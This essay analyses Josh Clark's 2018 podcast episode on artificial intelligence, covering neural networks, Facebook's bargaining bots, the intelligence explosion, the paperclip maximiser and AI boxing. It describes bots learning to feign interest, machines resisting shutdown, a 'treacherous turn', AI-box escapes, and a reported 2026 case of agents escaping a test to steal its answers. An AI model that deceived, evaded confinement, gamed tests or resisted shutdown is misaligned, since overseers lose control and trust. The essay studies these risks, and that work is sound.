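# Josh Clark's "The End of the World" Episode on Artificial Intelligence

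## The series, its experts and its account of how AI learns

"Artificial Intelligence" is the fifth episode of *The End of the World with Josh Clark*, a ten-part podcast about how humanity might end. iHeart released the 41-minute episode on 16 November 2018. Clark argues that a machine able to improve itself could outgrow human control, and that nobody knows how to make such a machine care about people. He first gives a short history of how computers learn, using a handful of examples, some more accurate than others.

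Clark is a broadcaster who has hosted *Stuff You Should Know*, a general-knowledge podcast that grew out of the website HowStuffWorks, since 2008. He and his co-host, Chuck Bryant, talk without a script, whereas *The End of the World* has a single narrator, interviews with academics and an original score by Point Lobo. In its press release *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018), iHeartMedia promised an account of the existential risks that may come from technology people are only beginning to develop. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

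The series starts from the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations, and from the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that some barrier, the Great Filter, stops life from spreading through it. Clark worries that the barrier lies ahead of humanity, in technologies that a species learns to build before it is wise enough to handle them. Episode five is about one such technology, superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task.

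### The experts

The hosting page for the *Artificial Intelligence* episode of *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* lists three interviewees. Nick Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher who founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute. David Pearce, also a philosopher, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+, whose members hold that people can and should use technology to change what they are. The page describes Sebastian Farquhar as another Oxford philosopher.

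The argument also draws on two thinkers whom Clark only quotes. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Clark takes the term "friendliness", meaning an AI's built-in concern for human well-being, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety.

Bostrom contributed by far the most to the series. Clark told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that it is "largely based on the work of a guy named Nick Bostrom" and that he had interviewed Bostrom about three times. They were speaking on an episode of StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* that Apple's *Josh Clark* page dates to 1 February 2019. An assistant had told Clark that Bostrom does a cost-benefit analysis of every media request. Clark was flattered to have passed until he realized that Bostrom was probably using him to reach more people, which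 seems a fair description of the arrangement. He also told Tyson that academics write about these risks in papers that outsiders find dry and full of jargon, and that he created the podcast to make those papers understandable to everyone else.

The series is mostly a popular version of one philosopher's view. Pearce co-founded the transhumanist association with Bostrom, and Farquhar worked at Bostrom's university. Because of these ties, agreement among the guests counts for less than it would among strangers.

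### From a factory robot to a picture of a cat

The episode opens with Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, who was killed by a robot in January 1979. The robot, a one-ton cart with an arm, fetched parts from a tall storage rack. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, it was working too slowly, and Williams was getting a part himself when the arm struck his head. Sullivan, the presiding judge in a later appeal, wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death 26 January, a day later than the usual date. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million to his family, who had argued that the robot lacked safety mechanisms, including a noise to warn people it was near.

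Williams's death is weak evidence about artificial intelligence. The cart had little or no intelligence, and a working alarm or a switched-off power supply might well have saved him. The case relates to Clark's later argument by analogy, because it shows that a machine can kill a person who is in the way of its task without anything resembling malice.

Clark next describes a machine that sorts red balls from green. A programmer who builds one by hand has to define red and green and specify what to do with each. The rules work until an orange ball turns up or the light changes, and then the programmer has to write more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a far more complex machine of this kind, but it could only play chess. It searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with a formula that its engineers had largely worked out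 with the help of strong players.

Hand-written rules worked poorly on problems messier than chess, and the disappointment contributed to an AI winter, a period when funding and interest fall sharply. The order of Clark's examples simplifies the history. Historians usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one beginning in the late 1980s, so Deep Blue won its match after the worst was over.

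The episode then describes a layered network that recognises a cat. A neural network is a program of layered, connected units that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. A photograph enters it as a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer, where other units do the same. The last layer's output classifies the picture as cat or no cat. At first the weights are random and the output is useless. Training usually relies on an algorithm that compares each output with the right answer, calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this over many pictures. In a trained network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and the later ones to larger shapes, such as an ear.

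On StarTalk, Clark dated the breakthrough to about 2006 and described it as putting a neural network in front of YouTube to find out what makes a cat picture a cat picture. He conflated two events. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published an influential method for training deep networks one layer at a time, while the YouTube cats come from a 2012 Google experiment. Neural networks themselves date back to the 1950s.

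People don't write the weights of a trained network, and they can't tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer. Clark calls such a network a "black box" because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but very little of what happens in between. He illustrates this with two real systems, and his account can be checked against the original papers on both.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

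The first system Clark describes is a pair of Facebook chatbots that drifted out of English into gibberish. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) tried to teach programs to haggle. Two players see the same small pile of books, hats and balls and have to divide it by exchanging messages. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth, adding up to 10 points for the whole pile, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers paid people online to play, collected 5,808 of these conversations, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly because it compromised too readily.

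For the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. The bot bargained with another bot, and its points determined how its weights changed. When the researchers let both bots change in this way, their messages became gibberish. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints an exchange from *The Atlantic* in which one bot keeps repeating "to me" and the other answers with strings of "i" and full stops. The gibberish that Clark uses does not appear in the paper by Lewis and colleagues, which covers this behaviour in a sentence or two.

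The bots drifted from ordinary English because their score depended only on the deal. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* repeats a remark by Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." If a garbled message led the partner to a good split, training reinforced it, and since the partner was changing too, nothing pulled the pair back towards ordinary sentences. To fix this, the researchers stopped training one bot after it had learned to imitate humans, let only the other keep learning, and trained the learner on human conversation again after every four rounds of practice. Facebook's *deal or no deal training ai bots to negotiate* gives the same explanation, which is hard to reconcile with The Week's headline about a shutdown.

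It is doubtful whether the drifted English was a language. A Facebook spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that such exchanges sometimes still ended in a deal, so the strings may have carried some information. The linguist writing at Language Log thought it unclear whether they had anything like the word and sentence structure of a human language, and expected no later language to develop from them.

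Another result in the same paper would have supported Clark's argument better. The strongest bot drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average outcome. In one game, the two hats were worth 10 points in total to it and the other items were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When that was refused, it "gave up" the books as well and got both hats, for a perfect score. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this feigned interest and wrote that their bots had learnt to deceive without anyone designing them to. "Deceive" may be too strong a word for choosing the message that did best in simulation. But the program found a manipulative tactic by pursuing a score, and it used that tactic in readable English, so its behaviour is closer to Clark's fears and easier to inspect than the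 gibberish.

Hard bargaining also led to fewer agreements. Against people, this bot averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, but only 57 percent of its negotiations ended in agreement, compared with 77 percent for the bot that merely imitated. Many people chose to get no points rather than give in.

### Deep Patient

Clark's second system is Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from hospital records. He says it predicts 93 diseases, including schizophrenia, and implies that it competes with doctors. *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a test on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, with an accuracy of 92.9 percent. Clark may have mistaken the accuracy figure for the number of diseases.

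The system works in two steps. In the first, a three-layer network was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, each a list of about 41,000 entries covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, tests and doctors' notes. The network compressed a list x into a much shorter code, y = s(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a set of offsets and s is a function that squeezes each result into a fixed range. It was trained to rebuild the original list from this code. The researchers blanked out some entries at random, so the network could succeed only by learning which items tend to occur together. The result was a description of each patient in 500 numbers.

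Those numbers do not name a disease. For the second step the researchers took 200,000 other patients and trained a separate, more conventional classifier for each illness on them, using the diagnoses that doctors had recorded. They then asked which of the test patients would receive a new diagnosis in 2014, and compared Deep Patient with the raw records and with four standard methods of compressing data:

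| Method | Ranking score (AUC) | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.072 |
| K-means clustering | 0.672 | 0.887 | 0.093 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.695 | 0.882 | 0.101 |
| Deep Patient | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

Miotto and colleagues compared algorithms only with each other and used doctors' diagnoses as the answer key, so their results cannot show that the system beats a doctor.

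The accuracy figure also makes the system look better than it is, because most patients do not develop most diseases in a given year, and a program that always predicted "no" would be right nearly all the time. The Gaussian mixture model came second on accuracy but last on the other two measures, AUC and F-score. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops a disease than to one who does not, and guessing would score 0.5. The F-score combines how many of the system's positive predictions were right with how many of the actual cases it caught, and a perfect system would score 1. Deep Patient was clearly the best of the six by these measures, but still some way from perfect. Among patients who did get a new diagnosis within 180 days, the disease it ranked first was correct about 42 percent of the time.

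Press accounts made much of the mystery of how Deep Patient predicted schizophrenia. Its AUC for the disorder was 0.853. A simpler method that used the raw records without a deep network reached 0.791, so it captured much of the signal.

Clark's version is closer to those press accounts than to the paper. The journalist Will Knight, in *There's A Dark Secret At The Heart Of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the program had found its patterns "without any expert instruction". Clark goes too far when he draws a similar lesson about neural networks in general, that they learn without human guidance. On StarTalk he spoke of networks that "learn on their own". The first step of Deep Patient was "unsupervised", which means only that the training data was not labelled with right answers. People still chose the records, designed the network and decided what it should minimise. In the second step,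 the classifiers learned from doctors' diagnoses, and a practising physician had gone through the list of diseases and removed those that could not be predicted from the records. Facebook's bots, likewise, started from thousands of human conversations and were trained to maximise points that people had assigned. Clark is right that nobody tells a network which patterns to use, but people do set its goal, and what they leave out affects the result. The bots stopped speaking English because their goal gave them no reason to continue.

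His claim about the black box is better supported. Miotto and colleagues conceded that the features their network had learned are not easy to interpret. According to Brandt, in *Deep Learning*, Joel Dudley, who led the team, admitted that they could build such models without knowing how they work. Researchers have since partly explained how a language model works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps behind a model's answers and found it choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

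## The intelligence explosion, the Netflix algorithm and the paperclip factory

A network that nobody fully understands does little harm when it is only negotiating over hats, but Clark worries about what happens once such a network can write software, since AI is itself software. In an interview for TechRadar's *'AI could send us back to the stone age'*, he described a machine that writes better and better versions of itself until it outdoes every human programmer, "and at that point, we are toast". He takes the argument from I. J. Good.

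### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the whole argument into three sentences, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote in full. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
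2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute. If people manage to build a machine that is much better than they are at building machines, it should be able to match their work and probably improve on it. The fourth step is weaker, because one improvement does not guarantee a long series of them, and Good asserts it with the word "unquestionably" instead of arguing for it.

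Clark restores the condition at the end and rightly complains that people usually drop it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stops the quotation just before the condition, although MIRI works on the problem that the condition raises. TechRadar's interview with Clark also leaves it out.

Good made only the happy ending depend on the machine being docile; the explosion would happen either way. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and a machine that was not docile could give a false explanation. Good had been blunter six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he expected the explosion to lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" and thought it important to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". That aim is closer to what Clark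 calls friendliness, because it concerns what the machine pursues and not just whether it obeys.

Clark illustrates how far behind people might fall by comparing the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between Einstein and an earthworm. The comparison is vivid but not based on measurement, since no existing scale covers both Einstein and an earthworm. He gave TechRadar a milder version, in which people become "the chimpanzees of the 21st century". That version is enough for his purposes, because even though chimpanzees are our close relatives, their survival depends largely on what humans do with their forests.

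The same ability is why people would want such a machine. Clark described to TechRadar an AI that could "take care of humans' every need for eternity". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected that a superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and extend human life indefinitely. He also thought it could protect humanity from other existential risks, and concluded that people should build it as soon as possible, though with great care. Clark's best-known warning, the paperclip factory, comes from the same paper.

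### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Recursive self-improvement means a machine writes a better version of itself, which then writes a better one again. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how the size of each gain compares with the one before. Suppose a program starts with an ability of 100 arbitrary units and its first rewrite adds 10.

| Rewrites | Each gain is half the last | Every gain is the same | Each gain is 1.5 times the last |
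|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 120.0 | 200 | 1,233 |
| 20 | 120.0 | 300 | 66,585 |

All three programs improve themselves recursively, and after one rewrite they are indistinguishable. If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, the total gain after n rewrites is g(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹). When r is less than 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r), which is 20 for g = 10 and r = 0.5. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

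Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues stress in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a machine that has made itself smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement, which raises r. But programmers of any kind tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers it. Good's argument includes only the first effect.

The speed of the rewrites matters as well. If the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, an unlimited number would fit into two years, and even the program with steady gains would improve without limit. Bostrom suggested that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". That would require nearly all the work to happen on existing computers, since building a chip factory takes years however clever the designer is.

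### Four machines with the wrong goal

A superintelligence could be harmless if it had the right goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that high intelligence does not guarantee such goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial or terrible one. Clark discusses several examples of powerful machines whose goals lead to bad outcomes.

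One example is the program that recommends films on Netflix. Its job is harmless and would not necessarily change if it became superintelligent. Clark told TechRadar a version of the story about Google Translate, in which he saw no "inherent danger" in a translator becoming superintelligent, because it would just be very good at translating. It would be dangerous if it needed things that people also need. If a recommender predicts tastes slightly better with every computer it gains, it always has a use for one more, and computers take up land and electricity. People would then be in a "resource conflict with the most intelligent being in the universe".

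Clark's story leaves out how Netflix's recommender starts making plans and carrying them out. The recommender ranks films and cannot order a server, let alone seize a power station. Clark has to assume that it gains this ability as it becomes more intelligent. In 2003, Bostrom treated intelligence and planning as separable. He thought that a specialised superintelligence able to think only about a restricted set of problems might be feasible, whereas a general one would make its own plans.

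The paperclip factory avoids this difficulty because a machine that runs a factory already acts on the world. Suppose its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it makes the factory more efficient, and everyone is pleased. Then it runs short of steel and power, so it tries to acquire more. Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Improving its own intelligence is also an instrumental goal, since better plans yield more paperclips. So are keeping its present goal and avoiding being switched off, because the machine would make fewer paperclips if its owners shut it down or reprogrammed it to make staplers. People own most of the steel and land and may try to stop the machine, so it takes what they have and makes sure they cannot take it back.

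Almost nothing in this chain depends on paperclips, and a goal such as recommending films would work as well. Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A common doubt is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, which is one of the questions in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Bostrom's argument does not require such a desire, since his machine acquires power only as a means of making paperclips.

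Bostrom's original version is very short. In one passage of the 2003 paper, he mentions a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that resists any attempt to change that goal. In another, it turns the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, traces the idea to conversations between him and Bostrom in about 2003. According to the entry, they picked paperclips because the subject carries little emotional weight. They imagined that people had tried to give the machine some other goal and it ended up with one that looks arbitrary to them, but the entry notes that many people have since misread the story as being about a machine ordered to make paperclips.

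Clark's factory follows the popular reading, in which the machine does its assigned job too well. Bostrom's paper fits either reading, since he attributes the disaster only to a "big mistake" by well-meaning programmers. But the two readings call for different remedies. More careful instructions might prevent the disaster in Clark's factory, but would not help if training failed to instil the goal they described.

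Clark's remark that people are made of atoms comes from a different source, Yudkowsky's (2008) *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in which the machine neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms" that it could use for something else. Yudkowsky was describing a machine with molecular nanotechnology that could rebuild matter atom by atom across the solar system. Without such technology, human bodies are a poor raw material. An adult contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips. A machine limited to ordinary industry would be more of a threat to people's land, food and electricity, or to anyone able to interfere with it.

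In another of Clark's examples, people tell the machine to make everyone happy, and it drugs them all. Yudkowsky has a similar example. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* cites his 2008 chapter for a machine whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and which ends up covering the galaxy with "tiny smiling faces". Clark's machine misinterprets its order, whereas Yudkowsky's pursues exactly the goal its designers gave it, which was a bad measure of what they wanted.

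David Pearce describes a machine that values all sentient life and judges humans to be harmful. It cares about others and understands its instructions, and it has some evidence for its judgement, since people kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. But that judgement alone is far from a sufficient reason to get rid of humanity. People are sentient too, so the machine would have to value them, and a superintelligence could presumably find a gentler way to end factory farming, such as making cheaper, tastier meat without animals. The example works better as a warning about moral disagreement. Bostrom wanted a friendly machine to share its benefits with all humans and "many other sentient creatures", without settling how much each should get.

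### The "stupidest while loop"

An anonymous listener who posted notes on the series thought Clark's superintelligence was contradictory. It understands people well enough to trick them, manipulate their institutions and anticipate anything they might do to stop it, yet it is stuck in "the world's stupidest while loop" (a while loop is code that repeats as long as a condition holds). The listener asked why a machine that could end war and persuade everyone to be vaccinated would think that "make everyone happy" meant putting them all on heroin.

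The usual reply is that understanding what people meant is different from caring about it. Programmers have to set the machine's goal early, when it is too simple to notice a mistake in it. Later the machine may understand what they intended, but it would treat this only as another fact about the world, useful for predicting what they will do. It compares its options by how many paperclips they produce, and adopting the programmers' intention would produce fewer. Similarly, many people know that sex evolved because it produces children, and they use contraception anyway.

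Great skill and a crude goal also seem compatible in practice. Facebook's best negotiating bot learned to feign interest in books it did not need, but its only goal was still to collect points. In 2003, Bostrom proposed getting around the problem by enlisting the superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind a request. But someone must first build a machine with the goal of following that intention, and must work out how to do so before there is a superintelligence to ask.

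This reply works for the paperclip example, which doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone, but not for the happiness example as Clark tells it, in which the machine does misunderstand. If a machine confused happiness with heroin while it was still weak, people would notice and could correct it. A machine powerful enough to drug the whole world against its will would have to know a great deal about what people want, if only to overcome their resistance. Clark could repair the example by making it more like Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. A machine trained to maximise some measurement of happiness, such as a brain signal, might hand out the drugs even though it fully understood how horrified people were.

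Researchers still worry that an AI could understand an order but not carry it out as intended. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises the researcher Paul Christiano's view that current alignment work aims for a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

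The listener's objection still has some force, even against the paperclip machine. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would protect its goal, but by his own account this applies to one with an explicit structure and a clearly identified top goal. He noted that humans may not have a top goal. Today's neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody writes a top goal into them, so it is an open question whether a much more capable one would pursue anything as single-mindedly as the paperclip machine.

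### What would keep the recursion going?

The same listener doubted that an AI could build another one smarter than itself, which would then do the same, and so on. AI is already helping to build better AI, though people still direct the work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. A speed-up at one moment cannot show whether later gains will grow or shrink.

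Some researchers can see how they might shrink. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report of a discussion on Patel's podcast in September 2026, describes two possible obstacles. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, suggested that further progress may require fundamentally new techniques that existing AI cannot invent, in which case the loop would reach a limit. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra pointed out that a loop running on its own has to propose goals, optimise for them, judge the results and propose new goals, all without going wrong for a long time. He thought that such autonomy, which comes naturally to people, might be among the hardest things for AI to copy.

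In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

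Much of their case for 2027 does not depend on an intelligence explosion. One of their simpler methods extends the recent improvement in "research taste" along a straight line, without further acceleration from automation, and still predicts the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another, based on researchers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, predicts mid-2028. Their full model includes the feedback from automation and gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The predicted date moves later when they also require a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May 2026.

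The forecast depends more on METR's report than on any other single piece of evidence, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Events after the superhuman researcher arrives are even more uncertain. A "naive extrapolation" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

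Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI self-improvement will compound for long. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he discusses the question with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters. In the disputed scenario, as Erdil describes it, the supply of computers stays fixed while better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use them, over many orders of magnitude, before the process "fizzles out". This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and puts its chance over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

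In terms of the table, they disagree about how long r would stay above 1 with no new hardware. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Patel had expected them to disagree more than they did. Both thought that, even at Erdil's odds, the prospect is serious enough that society needs a plan for it.

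## Confinement, friendliness and the off switch

Clark considers two plans for a superintelligence. People could lock it up, or they could make sure it cares about them before it becomes too powerful to correct. He takes the first plan from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses at length how people could keep such a machine from acting against them, known as the control problem.

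### Locking the machine up

Bostrom's most obvious measure is to confine the machine to a "box". The builders run it on a computer with no network connection, shield the room against radio signals, and let it answer questions on a screen. They can also limit its abilities by using slow hardware or telling it little about the world. They can set tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the machine down if, say, it tries to reach a network. Or they can reward it for good behaviour with something only they can supply.

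Clark objects that a superintelligence would foresee all this. But it might still be unable to escape, since it would have few tools while confined. The weakest part of the box is probably the person reading the screen. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text conversations, each with a person determined not to release him, and both let him out. The evidence is weak because he kept the transcripts private and little was at stake, but a superintelligence would presumably argue better than he did.

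Tripwires and tests are especially unreliable against a machine that can plan ahead. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because its builders would otherwise correct it, and stops once they no longer can. Its good behavior in confinement would then be poor evidence of how it would act later.

Much weaker machines have already escaped confinement. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a controlled cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. Escaping was a way to get those answers, so the agents didn't need to have freedom as a goal in itself.

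Clark's other objection is that a machine confined tightly enough to be safe would be of little use. This is mostly right, because anything the machine does for people has to have effects outside its confinement. If it designs a drug, someone has to make the drug and take it. The exception is work that people can check without trusting whoever did it. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so a confined machine that proves theorems might be both safe and valuable. A confined machine working as a doctor or manager would be much less so, and companies now sell agents for their ability to browse the web, run software and act.

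### Copying a mind

If no form of confinement can reliably hold an AI that has a reason to escape, people need an AI that has no such reason. Clark therefore turns from control to friendliness. Without friendliness, he told TechRadar, people would have "no reason to think" an AI "would act in our best interests". Researchers now usually use the term "alignment", which means making an AI's goals match what people want and covers most of what Clark has in mind.

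People want different things, so somebody would have to decide whose morals the machine learns. Even if everyone agreed, they would have to explain those morals to a machine, and Clark thinks humans "have a tendency not to get our point across very clearly". He discusses two routes to friendliness that would not require writing human values down.

One is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the original did. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it into very thin sheets, and scan each sheet with a powerful microscope. Software would trace every nerve cell from sheet to sheet and build a model of which cells connect and how strongly. If researchers also knew how each type of cell behaves, they could run the model on a computer, perhaps with a simulated body.

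Whatever makes a person kind or fair is somewhere in that wiring, even if nobody can put it into words, so an accurate copy should inherit it. The copy would already know that drugging the whole world is a bad way to make people happy.

The route assumes that a mind, including its consciousness, depends on how the parts of a brain work together and not on what they are made of. Philosophers dispute this, but safety depends only on how the copy reasons and acts. A copy that reasoned and acted like a kind person would be just as safe to live with if it felt nothing. Whether it felt anything would still matter for how people ought to treat it, and for anyone hoping to survive as a copy.

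A human conscience is also a limited safeguard. Many people have behaved badly once they had power over others, and no human has ever had the power of a mind that can run a thousand times faster or edit itself. The copy would also have one person's morality, so somebody would have to choose that person. Bostrom adds that partial success could be dangerous, because researchers who had learned how parts of the brain work might use that knowledge to build a powerful machine before they could copy a person's whole character.

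Brain emulation is a long way off in any case. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram.

### Asking what to ask for

Clark's other route is coherent extrapolated volition, in which people build a superintelligence solely to work out what humanity ought to ask a superintelligence for. (The automatic transcript on iHeart has "vision" for "volition", which may be a software error.)

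The idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would obey his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's underlying wish for the diamond his volition, and proposes that a machine estimate everyone's volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together.

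Extrapolation can go wrong, and Yudkowsky names three quantities for the machine to track:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not, has a muddled wish.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

These quantities determine how the machine handles conflict. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The machine needs much more agreement to steer the world towards something specific than to prevent something. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

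Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided it was obsolete, and left the correction in the text. He had confused a society that might be pleasant to live in with the machine that comes first, whose only purpose is "to ask what solution we want". He now thought the rules about influence belonged mainly to the pleasant society, and that a strong enough consensus might need to be able to rewrite the first machine completely. Clark's single-use machine is therefore a fair description of the idea. However, instead of reporting back and waiting, the machine might replace itself with whatever humanity wanted, which might not be an AI.

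Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone should check the result first. He considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But moral progress can horrify people from earlier times. Many Americans of 1800 would have vetoed the America of 2000, partly because it had abolished slavery and permitted interracial marriage.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the program would be enormously difficult to build, and human values may not converge. The second is probably less serious for safety than it first appears. If people's improved selves still disagreed about religion or property, a cautious machine would leave those questions alone. It could still act on the near-universal wish not to be killed, though it would be less helpful than its builders had hoped.

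The difficulty of building the machine is a more damaging objection. Yudkowsky thought the hardest part was designing a goal that survives the machine's rewriting of itself and doesn't wipe out humanity along the way, rather than choosing something nice for the AI to do. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what to do once somebody has solved that problem, so Clark's machine has to be superintelligent and already trustworthy before it can begin its one job.

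Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't entirely avoid the question of whose values count. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else, and proposed starting from every human alive. Those humans' extrapolated wishes would determine whether chimpanzees should count too. Pearce, who wants all sentient life to matter, might reasonably complain that this lets one species decide the rights of the others.

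### Why not turn it off?

Clark expects listeners to ask why people could not just turn a dangerous machine off. His first answer is that almost any goal, like the paperclip maker's, would give the machine a reason to stop them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, describes an exception. Suppose a machine's goal is to do what is good for people, but it isn't sure what that is. It estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it leaves the switch to a person who can tell a good plan from a bad one, the plan goes ahead only when it is good. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone.

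This depends on the machine respecting the person's judgement. If it expected people to misjudge such plans more than 40 percent of the time, it would do better to ignore their judgement. A superintelligence could easily come to expect this, perhaps correctly. The argument also offers no protection against the paperclip maker, whose goal does not depend on what people want.

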